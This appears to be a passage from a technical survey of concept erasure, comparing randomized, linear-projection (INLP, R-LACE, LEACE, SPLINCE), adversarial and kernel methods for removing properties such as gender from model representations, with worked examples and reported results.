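One can think of Z as a pair of vectors, the person's own and one that a counterpart of the other gender might have. The eraser makes the two equal as often as the distributions permit, which is with probability 1 − r. When they differ, someone who sees only Z does not know which one is the person's own.

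In the four-valued example from Rassouli and Gündüz, r is 0.358, so an eraser with access to the label can retain 1.39 bits, compared with 0.92 without it. For the two bell curves with equal variances, the optimal pairing loses 0.68 bits of information about X, while the rank and the fold, which doesn't need the label, each lose one bit.

### Doing without the label at no loss

Coban and colleagues ask when the term I(A;Z|X) can be zero. If it is zero, Z can be drawn from X alone, and the eraser reaches the limit H(X|A) without using the label. Whether it can be zero depends only on the distribution of X within each group, not on the groups' sizes.

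A necessary condition is that any vector found in two groups has the same probability in both. Suppose x has probability p among women and q among men, and let z be an output that x can produce. At the limit, the output and the gender together identify the vector, so every woman and every man with output z has vector x. The probability of z is then p·P(z|x) among women and q·P(z|x) among men. Full erasure makes these equal, so p = q. The four-valued example fails this condition, and so do the overlapping bell curves, whose densities agree only at zero.

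For a property with two values, the condition is also sufficient. The eraser outputs shared vectors unchanged and applies the strip construction to the rest. With three values, the condition is not always sufficient. Suppose English texts have vector x1 or x2, French texts x1 or x3, and German texts x2 or x3, always with probability 1/2 each. Every shared vector then has equal probabilities. Take any output that x1 can produce. German texts must be able to produce it too, so it can also come from x2 or x3. If it can come from x2, an English text with this output could have either x1 or x2. If it can come from x3, a French text with this output could have either x1 or x3. So no eraser working from X alone reaches H(X|A), which is one bit here. If the languages are equally common, the column test from the previous section shows that such an eraser can retain no information about X.

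In general, each output has to correspond to a set of vectors that contains exactly one vector from each group. An eraser can reach the limit if weights on such sets add up to the right probability for every vector. Here is a case that works, with every vector having probability 1/3 in each language where it occurs:

| Vector | Languages in which it occurs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | English, French | 1 |
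| x2 | English, German | 2 |
| x3 | French | 2 |
| x4 | German | 1 |
| x5 | English, French, German | 3 |

Each output covers every language once, and since no vector has to be split between outputs, the eraser is a fixed function.

Finding such sets means fitting pieces together without gaps or overlaps, and Coban and colleagues proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding every case would also give one for thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. Their proof turns any network of points into an erasure problem that is solvable exactly when the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. The problem remains NP-complete even if every group has just three vectors, each with probability 1/3. In the solvable cases the proof constructs, no vector needs splitting,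 so deciding whether a fixed function can reach the limit is equally hard.

The difficulty comes from the number of groups. Coban and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time doubles with each additional value of A but grows only polynomially with the number of vectors. For gender, checking the necessary condition is enough. For twenty languages, the doubling multiplies the running time by about a million, which is manageable, but for hundreds of authors the algorithm is infeasible.

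### Continuous data as a source of randomness

If every group's distribution is continuous, no random draws are needed, even without the label. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1950–51 that, for finitely many continuous distributions and any random rule with finitely many outputs, some fixed function gives each output the same probability as the random rule does under every one of the distributions. Dai and Feinberg (2010) restate the theorem in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets*.

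To see why the theorem holds, we can represent each set S of values of X as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of S among women and among men. Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that for continuous distributions these points fill a convex region, so any average of them also lies in the region. If a random rule outputs 1 with probability c(x), its probabilities of outputting 1 among women and among men form such an average. Some set S therefore has exactly the same pair of probabilities, so a fixed function that outputs 1 on S and 0 elsewhere has the same probability of outputting 1 in each group as the random rule.

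If a random rule hides gender, its fixed counterpart does too. This holds even for the bell curves with unequal variances, where the fold failed. It also shows a weakness of using retained information as a measure. For example, a random rule that ignores X and rolls a 1,000-sided die retains no information about X. Its fixed counterpart divides the values of X into 1,000 sets, each with probability 1/1,000 in every group, and so retains log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Those bits record which set x fell into, which may have nothing to do with anything a user cares about.

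The fixed function can be made to keep useful information, such as occupation. The theorem allows any finite number of distributions, so we can treat each combination of gender and occupation as a separate group, which makes 56 groups for the 28 occupations in the biographies. The fixed function then matches the random rule within each group, so a probe for occupation does exactly as well on its output as on the random rule's. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, prove a version that also preserves, in every group, the averages of finitely many scores that depend on both x and the output, such as squared error.

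Dai and Feinberg report that Edwards extended the theorem to countably many outputs, and that Loeb and Sun found a counterexample with a continuum of them. The following case shows why the theorem can fail with a continuum of outputs. Let X lie between 0 and 1, with density 1 in one group and 2x in the other, and let the random rule output x or −x with equal probability. A fixed function with the same output probabilities would have to flip the sign on a set that fills exactly half of every interval, however short, and no such set exists.

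### What the fixed function costs

The theorem guarantees that a function exists, but it may be a strange one. A simple way to imitate a coin flip is to use the fine digits of x. For example, if x = 0.41738, the function keeps 0.417 as the value, treats the remaining digits as the number 0.38, and outputs heads if 0.38 is below c(0.417), the chance of heads that the random rule prescribes. A smooth density barely changes over an interval of width 0.001, so the remaining digits are almost evenly spread in both groups.

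They are almost, but not exactly, evenly spread. For the bell curves with equal variances, the chance of heads within such an interval can differ between women and men by 0.025 percentage points. Removing this difference means adjusting the cut-off in every interval, which requires the exact density of each group, and nobody has these densities for a language model's vectors.

Computers also store only finitely many digits. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so the fine digits this recipe uses would be lost. Strictly speaking, every stored vector is therefore an atom. A vector with hundreds of coordinates has so many possible values that each atom may have a tiny probability, and the remaining coordinates can supply the randomness, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

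Atoms are much larger in a finite sample. Suppose it contains 500 women and 501 men, all with different vectors. For the output to be exactly independent of gender within the sample, each cell must contain the same fraction of the women as of the men. Since 500 and 501 have no common factor, the only such cell contains everybody. With one fewer man, a fixed function could pair each woman with a different man and give both the same output. We learn little from either result about a new biography, whose vector isn't in the sample.

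Research on classifiers finds the same dependence on atoms. A classifier typically relies on a score, the probability that the correct answer is "yes" for a given x. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that when the score has atoms, fixed classifiers can perform worse than randomized ones on some measures. It relates this gap to a result by Cotter and colleagues, who used the atoms' probability to give a lower bound on the error of a fixed classifier that imitates a randomized one.

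Small atoms matter little if an approximate guarantee is enough. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) converts a classifier with random predictions into a fixed one by making all the random choices once and keeping them. The bound on its error stays the same for Gaussian inputs and for inputs spread evenly over the corners of a cube with enough dimensions, where every corner is an atom. Seventeen dimensions are enough to keep the error within one percentage point of the target with 95% probability. The harm can be larger under fairness constraints. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) accepts that a fixed version may lose some accuracy or mildly violate the constraint.

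Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study what the conversion does to individuals. Let f(x) be the probability that a random classifier accepts a person with features x. They compare three ways to replace it with a fixed rule, each of which accepts x when f(x) is at least some threshold:

- **A threshold from a hash.** Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan divide the inputs into buckets and use a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles its input, to give each bucket its own threshold. The overall acceptance rate stays close to the intended one, but similar people can land in different buckets. Wu and colleagues construct data on which f treats similar people alike and the fixed rule separates every pair about half the time.
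- **One threshold for everyone.** Drawing a single threshold at random treats similar people as consistently as f did, on average over the draw. The acceptance rate can be far off, though. If f(x) is 1/2 for everybody, the rule accepts all of them or none.
- **A threshold from a locality-sensitive hash.** This kind of hash separates two people with a probability equal to the distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, so close neighbours usually share a threshold. In one worked example, the fixed rule gives the same decision to at least 76% of pairs within distance 1/20, with probability at least 3/4.

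Some inconsistency is unavoidable because any fixed rule that accepts some people and rejects others has a boundary, and two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of it.

The same methods would turn a randomized eraser into a fixed one, but the fixed one would leak a little information about the erased property. Suppose the random rule outputs 1 half the time whatever x is, and an ordinary hash spreads each group evenly over 10,000 buckets. The share of a group that gets output 1 then typically differs from one half by about half a percentage point, and this deviation can be different for women and men. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for protected groups to future work.

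Sending similar inputs to different buckets is a privacy problem as well as a fairness problem. Hashing the same biography again with a fixed hash reveals nothing new, but people post slightly different versions of their biographies on different websites. If the hash sends two versions to different buckets, the outputs are in effect two separate draws for one person, which can reveal that person's gender. A locality-sensitive hash makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

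## Erasing with a linear projection

The most popular fixed erasers, linear projections, are also the simplest. They remove each vector's component along a few directions and leave the rest unchanged. A projection cannot reproduce the folds and fine-digit tricks of the previous section, but it is easy to compute from a few averages.

The same small example illustrates all the methods below. Two groups are equally common, and A is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. X has two coordinates, x1 and x2, which follow bell curves within each group. The first group has mean (1,0) and the second (−1,0). In both groups, x1 has variance 1, x2 has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Over the whole population, the covariance matrix Σ has rows (2,1) and (1,2), and the covariance of X with A is c = (1,0). With two groups, c always points along the difference between their means. The best possible probe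 here is linear, and it identifies the group correctly 92% of the time.

### Removing one direction, then another

To remove a direction v of length 1, an eraser subtracts from X its component along v:

Z = X − (v·X)v.

This is an orthogonal projection. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 used principal component analysis to find a gender subspace in word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg later showed that removing this subspace left some of the gender bias in the vectors.

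The projection has to remove the component completely. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested a soft filter that shrinks some directions of a language model's vectors without deleting them. A newly trained linear probe compensated with larger weights, and its average accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

In 2020 Ravfogel and other researchers proposed *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which uses a linear probe to choose the direction to remove. It trains the probe to predict A, projects out the probe's weight vector, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing.

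The best direction for reading a property is usually the wrong one to delete. In the example, the probe weights x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to −1. The x2 term, which has the same distribution in both groups, cancels part of the noise in x1. Projecting out the direction (2,−1) leaves only the combination x1 + 2x2. This still contains x1, so a new probe is right 61% of the time. The second round deletes that combination too, which leaves nothing of X, although deleting x1 alone would have been enough.

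Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the probe is a linear regression. In practice, the excess can be large. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part of speech, with 18 possible tags, from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a linear probe still predicted the tag better than always guessing the most common one. Their own method, LEACE, needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

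### A game between probe and projection

R-LACE, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, makes the probe and the projection opponents. The user fixes the number of directions to delete, k, ideally the smallest number that works. The probe chooses its weights w to make its loss small, while the eraser chooses an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions and makes the same loss large:

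min over w, max over P, of the total loss of w·PX as a prediction of A.

For linear regression on a single numerical property, deleting the direction c solves the game exactly. PX then has no covariance with A, so the best linear regression is a constant. In the example, this deletes x1 and gives (0, x2).

They found no exact formula for classification. The obstacle is that the set of orthogonal projections isn't convex, since the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger, convex set called the Fantope, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates between a gradient step for the probe and one for the matrix, and moves the matrix back into the set whenever it leaves.

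### Why equal means are exactly what is needed

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does not need the search. It uses the fact, stated in the first section, that linear guardedness holds exactly when all groups have the same mean.

Suppose first that the means are equal. A linear probe outputs a score b + w·Z and pays a loss ℓ that is convex in the score. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so within group a

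E[ℓ(b + w·Z, a) | A = a] ≥ ℓ(b + w·E[Z | A = a], a) = ℓ(b + w·E[Z], a).

The right-hand side is the loss a probe would have if it ignored Z and always output the constant b + w·E[Z]. Averaging over the groups shows that every linear probe has a loss at least as high as that of some constant guess.

Now suppose that two groups have different means. Code A as 0 or 1, let p be the probability of 1, and train a logistic regression with the usual cross-entropy loss. The best constant guess is p, with all the weights at zero. At that point, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

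E[(p − A)Z] = −Cov(Z,A) = −p(1 − p)·(E[Z | A = 1] − E[Z | A = 0]).

This isn't zero, so moving the weights a small step towards the difference in means brings the loss below that of the best constant prediction. Z is therefore not linearly guarded. With more than two groups, the same calculation applies to each group's weight vector.

### The smallest edit

If the eraser has the form Z = PX + b, then Cov(Z,A) = P·Cov(X,A). Linear guardedness therefore requires only that the matrix P send Cov(X,A) to zero. Many matrices do. LEACE uses the one that minimises the mean squared change, E‖Z − X‖². For a property with two values, it is

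Z = X − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(X − E[X])) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

We can derive this one coordinate at a time. The eraser must subtract from coordinate i a linear function of X whose covariance with A is cᵢ, and that function should have as little variance as possible. Of the linear functions with a given covariance with A, the one with the least variance is a multiple of the best linear predictor of A, whose weights are Σ⁻¹c.

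LEACE uses the weights Σ⁻¹c to estimate how much of the property a vector contains, then shifts the vector along a different direction, c. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and plain projection uses the difference in means for both.

Belrose and colleagues write the general formula, which covers properties with any number of values, as

Z = X − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (X − E[X]),

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Σ^(−1/2)·Cov(X,A). (If some direction of X never varies, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) is called *whitening*. Whitened data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. The method finds the part of the whitened vector that correlates with A, multiplies by Σ^(1/2) to return to the original coordinates, and subtracts the result from X.

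Whitening matters because correlated coordinates contain information about each other. Deleting x1 outright loses information that x2 could have partly restored. Once the coordinates are uncorrelated, the remaining part doesn't help predict the deleted part, so an orthogonal projection is the best one can do.

In the example, Σ⁻¹c = (2/3, −1/3) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 2/3, so

Z = (x1, x2) − (1,0)·(x1 − x2/2) = (x2/2, x2).

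The best linear prediction of x1 from x2 is x2/2, and LEACE replaces x1 with this prediction. The output still contains no information about A because it depends only on x2, which contains none. The mean squared change is the variance of x1 − x2/2, which is 2 − 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Orthogonal projection gives (0, x2), and its mean squared change is the variance of x1, which is 2.

LEACE's slanted projection can make some vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer of a language model, the vectors in some models grew without limit at certain layers. They addressed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection. Both matrices send Cov(X,A) to zero, so their weighted average does too, and the guarantee still holds.

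### Protecting the task as well

LEACE does not account for how the vectors are used. If the direction c overlaps with a direction that a task uses, performance on that task drops. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two unit vectors have inner product ρ, projecting out one reduces the other's squared length to 1 − ρ².

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection called SPLINCE that removes the covariance with the property and leaves the covariance with a task label Y exactly as it was. Let t = Cov(X,Y). The matrix must send c to zero and keep t in place. For a property with two values, this means choosing a reading direction u with u·t = 0 and u·c = 1:

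Z = X − c · (u·(X − E[X])).

Such a u exists unless t is parallel to c. With more than two coordinates, many such u exist, and the smallest edit uses the one for which u·X varies least.

Suppose that in the example t = (1,1). Then u = (1,−1), and SPLINCE outputs (x2, x2). The covariance with the task is still (1,1), whereas LEACE reduces it to (1/2, 1). The table compares all the methods:

| Method | Output | Mean squared change | Best probe afterwards |
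|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x1, x2) | 0 | 92% |
| INLP, one round | (s, 2s), with s = (x1 + 2x2)/5 | 1.2 | 61% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |
| R-LACE or plain projection | (0, x2) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x2/2, x2) | 1.5 | 50% |
| SPLINCE | (x2, x2) | 2 | 50% |

The last three outputs contain exactly the same information, x2. A new linear classifier trained on any of them, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions. He and colleagues note that this is true of LEACE and SPLINCE whenever the property has two values, because both delete the same single direction. The choice between them matters when the rest of a network has to use the edited vector without being retrained, or when a penalty on large weights discourages a classifier from relying on a faint signal.

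Protecting the task also has the drawback of greatly stretching some vectors when t and c are nearly parallel. *Hidden not Deleted* shows that a matrix that preserves one direction and deletes another must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.41 in the example and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99.

Neither method hides the property from someone who also knows the task label. Write q for the share of patients with a collapsed lung, r₁ and r₀ for the share with a chest tube among patients with and without one, and m₁ and m₀ for the mean erased vectors of those two sets of patients. Then

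Cov(Z,A) = average of Cov(Z,A | Y) + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE and SPLINCE make the left side zero. In the X-ray data of He and colleagues, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. If a linear classifier can still detect collapsed lungs from a difference in mean vectors, the last term isn't zero, and the average has to cancel it. So the mean vectors of patients with and without a tube must differ within at least one diagnosis.

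These two goals conflict, and no linear method can achieve both. He et al. choose the other goal. Their variant, TC-LEACE, removes the difference in means within each diagnosis by erasing at most two directions, and Z keeps whatever information the diagnosis itself gives about the tube. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost under LEACE. This seems the better goal for shared medical vectors, since the recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis.

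### What a downstream classifier can still reveal

People often erase gender from a representation so that a classifier trained on that representation won't use gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether erasure achieves this. A representation Z is *log-linearly guarded* against a property A when no log-linear model (logistic regression or its multiclass version) predicts A from Z appreciably better than a constant guess.

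If no linear probe can predict the group much better than chance, a linear yes-or-no classifier must accept both groups at nearly the same rate. Suppose the two groups are equally common and every linear probe for the group has accuracy below 1/2 + ε. A linear classifier that accepts a share s₁ of the first group and s₀ of the second can be used as a probe that guesses the first group whenever it accepts. This probe is right with probability 1/2 + (s₁ − s₀)/2, so the acceptance rates must differ by less than 2ε. The bound holds even if the correct answer is yes more often for one group than for the other.

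The argument depends on a limit on accuracy, but LEACE guarantees a limit on loss. If the group means are equal, a linear classifier's average *score* is the same in every group, but its acceptance rates can still differ. In the first section's example, where Z is 0 for every man and −1 or +1 for every woman, a cut-off at 0.5 accepts half of the women and none of the men. The loss-based guarantee in the log-linear paper avoids this problem only by restricting probes to two output probabilities.

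The guarantee can fail completely when a classifier trained on the vectors has more than two classes. Suppose one group's vectors are at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and the other's are at (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both groups have mean zero, so no linear probe can lower its loss by using the vector. But a classifier trained to predict the quadrant computes four linear scores and then takes a nonlinear step, picking the largest. Its prediction reveals the group every time.

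After R-LACE had removed gender from BERT's vectors of the biographies, the researchers trained classifiers specifically to leak it. They needed only 4 to 8 classes to recover almost all the gender information. Classifiers trained for a useful task may leak far less. Those trained to tell two occupations apart revealed much less about gender than the original vectors did.

Retraining the classifier can by itself undo part of the benefit, though. On the biographies, LEACE had more than halved the typical gap between women's and men's recognition rates, to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

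### What stays in the vector

A linear projection can erase the property completely when every group is Gaussian and all groups have the same covariance matrix. After any linear map, the groups are still Gaussian and still share a covariance matrix, so a projection that makes their means equal also makes their distributions identical. No probe, linear or not, can then do better than guessing, which is why the best probe scores 50% in the table's last column.

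Even then, the projection may discard more information than necessary. On the previous section's two bell curves with equal variances, LEACE has only one direction to delete, so it outputs a constant, whereas the fold loses only one bit.

Unequal variances cause the opposite problem. Let X follow N(0,1) in one group and N(0,4) in the other. The means are equal, so the covariance with A is zero and LEACE returns X unchanged. But values far from zero are more common in the second group. The two densities cross at |x| = 1.36. The absolute value is below this for 83% of the first group and above it for 50% of the second, so a probe with this threshold is right about 66% of the time.

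Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found the same thing in a vision model that classifies birds. They used LEACE at a middle layer to remove information about whether the background was land or water. Afterward, the land and water groups had the same mean, but their covariances still had different orientations, and a nonlinear probe could still identify the background almost perfectly.

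The next step is to match the groups' covariances too. An eraser with access to the label can do this by whitening each group separately. Without the label, a linear eraser can keep only combinations of coordinates whose variances and covariances already agree across groups. No such combinations exist if one group varies more than the other in every direction.

Matching covariances is sufficient for Gaussian groups, but others can still differ in their higher moments, the averages of X³, X⁴ and so on. Toss three fair coins and count the heads. Let Z be the count given that it is even in one group, and given that it is odd in the other:

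- In the even group, Z is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise.
- In the odd group, Z is 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise.

Both groups have mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, yet a probe that checks whether Z is even always identifies the group. With n coins, the first n − 1 moments agree and this probe is still always right. So an eraser that matches a fixed list of moments is guaranteed to work only against probes that use those moments.

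### Why people use projections anyway

The first advantage of projection is that it takes little compute. LEACE needs the mean of X, its covariance matrix and its covariance with A, which a program can update as the data stream past, without storing any vectors. Belrose and colleagues found LEACE about a hundred times faster than R-LACE on the BERT vectors. The fitted eraser is a single matrix and a shift, and it works on a new vector without that vector's label. If the property has k values, the eraser deletes at most k − 1 directions.

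The guarantee is exact and covers every linear probe and every convex loss, which testing could not establish, but it applies only to the data used for fitting. On new data, the estimated means are slightly off. He and colleagues show that the squared difference left between the group means, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. For vectors of 768 numbers and 250,000 biographies, this ratio is 0.003. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE on only 120 examples with more than a thousand coordinates each, and new linear probes still averaged 66.3% on held-out data, where guessing would give 50%. INLP, with twenty directions deleted, did no better.

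Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering A without damaging X, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. X could contain A in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it. If they are right, a linear guarantee is the strongest that a general-purpose tool can offer. The Gaussian case shows that assumptions about the data can allow a stronger guarantee, but a user would have to check those assumptions.

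The most convincing use of projections is perhaps to study a model. If deleting the linear information about a property changes the model's output much more than deleting random directions does, the model was probably using that information. An eraser that changes the representation more than necessary also removes other information, which exaggerates the effect. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

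They also removed part of speech at every layer of larger language models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a prediction error of 0.69 bits per byte of text, and deleting random directions did not change it. LEACE raised the error to 1.73 bits. An orthogonal projection with the same linear guarantee raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 bits from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone. A researcher who used only the orthogonal projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

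A small effect is harder to interpret, since the model may recompute what the projection removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent. After one more attention sub-layer, a linear probe could predict that measure almost as well as it could without the erasure.

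## Training an eraser against an adversary or a dependence measure

A linear projection can only delete directions, so nonlinear probes may still recover the property from what remains. A neural network is a more flexible eraser because it can also fold and bend the space. No formula gives its weights, so it must be trained with a loss that measures how much information about A is left in Z. This measure can be based on the errors of a second network trained to predict A, or on a statistic that compares the groups directly.

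### A game between encoder and adversary

Adversarial removal trains three networks together. An encoder turns the input into Z, a task head predicts a label Y from Z, and an adversary predicts A from Z. If L_Y and L_A are the losses of the head and the adversary, the objective is

min over encoder and head, max over adversary, of L_Y − λ·L_A.

The number λ sets how much hiding A matters relative to the task. Each training step goes as follows:

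1. The encoder computes Z for a batch of inputs, and the head and the adversary make their predictions.
2. The head and the adversary each adjust their weights to lower their own loss.
3. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the head's loss and raise the adversary's.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary makes this possible in a single pass. It passes Z to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer to make a network's features similar across data sources. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines it, for λ = 1, by the equations R(z) = z and dR/dz = −I, which no function can satisfy together.

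Suppose the adversary can be any function and is always optimal. Its cross-entropy loss is then H(A|Z), and an encoder that raises this to H(A) erases A completely. If the task head is also optimal, the objective is equivalent to minimising λ·I(Z;A) − I(Z;Y). So when A and Y are correlated, Z can still contain some information about A even at the optimum, unless λ is large enough.

A real adversary's loss L_A is above H(A|Z), the loss of an ideal adversary, so H(A) − L_A is only a lower bound on the leakage. Training the encoder pushes this bound down, which it can do by removing information about A or by making A harder for this particular adversary to find.

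The usual encoder is trained with random starting weights and random batches, but the finished network is deterministic, so the limits on deterministic erasers apply to it. Training again with another random seed just produces a different deterministic encoder.

### Why a new probe succeeds where the adversary failed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether the adversary's failure meant that the property was gone. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of emojis they had deleted or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The property to be removed was the tweet author's race (approximated by dialect), gender or age. Each had two equally common values, so guessing would be right half the time. The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network now mostly obsolete.

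In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its vectors, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same data. The new probe was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other settings gave similar results:

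| Task | Property | New probe, no adversarial training | New probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Overfitting does not explain the gap, because new probes could recover the property even from the tweets the encoder was trained on. Probes trained on 90% of those tweets were right on 58.1% to 64.3% of the rest, depending on the task. Rare words may explain part of the gap. Tweets whose dialect new probes consistently recovered contained rarer words, which the encoder has few chances to adjust to during training.

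Stronger adversaries helped only a little. For race in the sentiment task, enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000 did not reduce leakage. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn the task. Transformers have the same problem. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT against an adversary as a comparison for R-LACE, gender remained just as easy to predict, whether the adversary was linear or not.

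The new probe had the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary's training must have failed to find weights that would have worked. For example, let A be +1 or −1, and let an encoder with a single weight s output Z = s·A. The adversary also has one weight, w, and predicts A from the sign of wZ. Its logistic loss depends only on the product ws. If both networks use the same small step size, gradient training keeps w² + s² constant, so the pair (w, s) moves in a circle and never settles at s = 0, the only value that removes A from Z. The adversary is right on half of the circle and wrong on the other half, but a new probe trained at almost any moment would be right every time.

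A new probe can fail for the same reason the adversary did. Akbari and colleagues trained a four-layer encoder to hide gender in the biographies, using a dependence penalty instead of an adversary. Neural-network probes did no better than guessing on its output, while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, predicted gender correctly about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions in the output, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the original output had contained the information in a form that was hard for neural networks to learn from.

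### When the probe relies on the task

A probe can also lead the eraser to remove the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this happens even when the property and the task are held in separate coordinates of X and the property's coordinates alone predict A perfectly. A linear probe can put weight on the task coordinates because doing so widens its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples.

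Take four equally common kinds of vector, with gender in the first coordinate and the task in the second. The last column shows the output after one round of iterative nullspace projection, the method that deletes a probe's weight direction:

| Gender | Task label | X | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman | No | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man | Yes | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
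| Man | No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally raises the margin to 1.41, the maximum, and a logistic probe converges to that solution with enough training. Deleting the direction (1,1) damages the task information and leaves some of the gender information. A task classifier that reads only the second coordinate is perfect before the projection. Afterward, it cannot classify half the people, and its score depends on gender.

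Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial removal with a linear encoder. Under their assumptions, some encoder that still uses the property gives the adversary the same accuracy as a clean encoder but gives the task head a wider margin, so it scores better on the training objective.

Their experiments used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They began with classifiers that did not use the property, because all their training examples had the same value of A. One of these judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Adversarial training made this classifier start relying on negation. For every non-zero correlation they tried between negation and contradiction, iterative nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

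How bad these results are depends on the aim. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that the property itself causes, and to keep task features that merely correlate with it. Full erasure must remove both, so some loss on the task is unavoidable. They also object that Elazar and Goldberg counted any recoverable property as a failure, since a classifier may not use everything its representation contains. This objection is fair if the goal is a fair classifier, but not if the goal is privacy. An eraser that damages the task and leaves the property in place fails at both goals.

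### Deleting a direction in a larger space

Kernels can extend linear projection to nonlinear probes. A *kernel* is a similarity score k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of two longer feature vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(x′). For example, when x is a single number, the kernel (xx′ + 1)² corresponds to the features x², √2·x and 1, so a linear probe on these features is a quadratic probe on x.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied the R-LACE game between probe and projection to such features and deleted one direction. Most applications cannot use the resulting feature vector, so they trained another network to find an ordinary vector whose features approximate it.

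They tested this on word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, probes using each of the kernels predicted the label correctly more than 99% of the time. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a probe using the same kernel was right 59% of the time on average, while one using a polynomial kernel with different settings was right 98% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%, whichever kernel the eraser had used.

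Each kernel has its own features, so deleting a direction from one kernel's features may leave the information in another's. At the ideal optimum, the projected features are linearly guarded, but Akbari and colleagues point out that this does not stop a probe that applies a nonlinear function to those same features.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is *characteristic*, meaning that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. Equal averages would therefore give full erasure if every projected feature vector belonged to an actual vector Z. But all of this kernel's feature vectors have length 1, and a projection shortens every vector it changes, so the changed vectors have no exact Z. The network that converts features back into vectors can only approximate one.

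### Spreading each group out

Another approach is to scatter the members of each group so widely that belonging to the group says little about where a vector lies. Two related methods measure the scatter with the *coding rate*, the number of bits needed to store a vector to precision ε under a Gaussian model. For vectors with d coordinates, it is

R(M) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)·M), where M = E[ZZᵀ].

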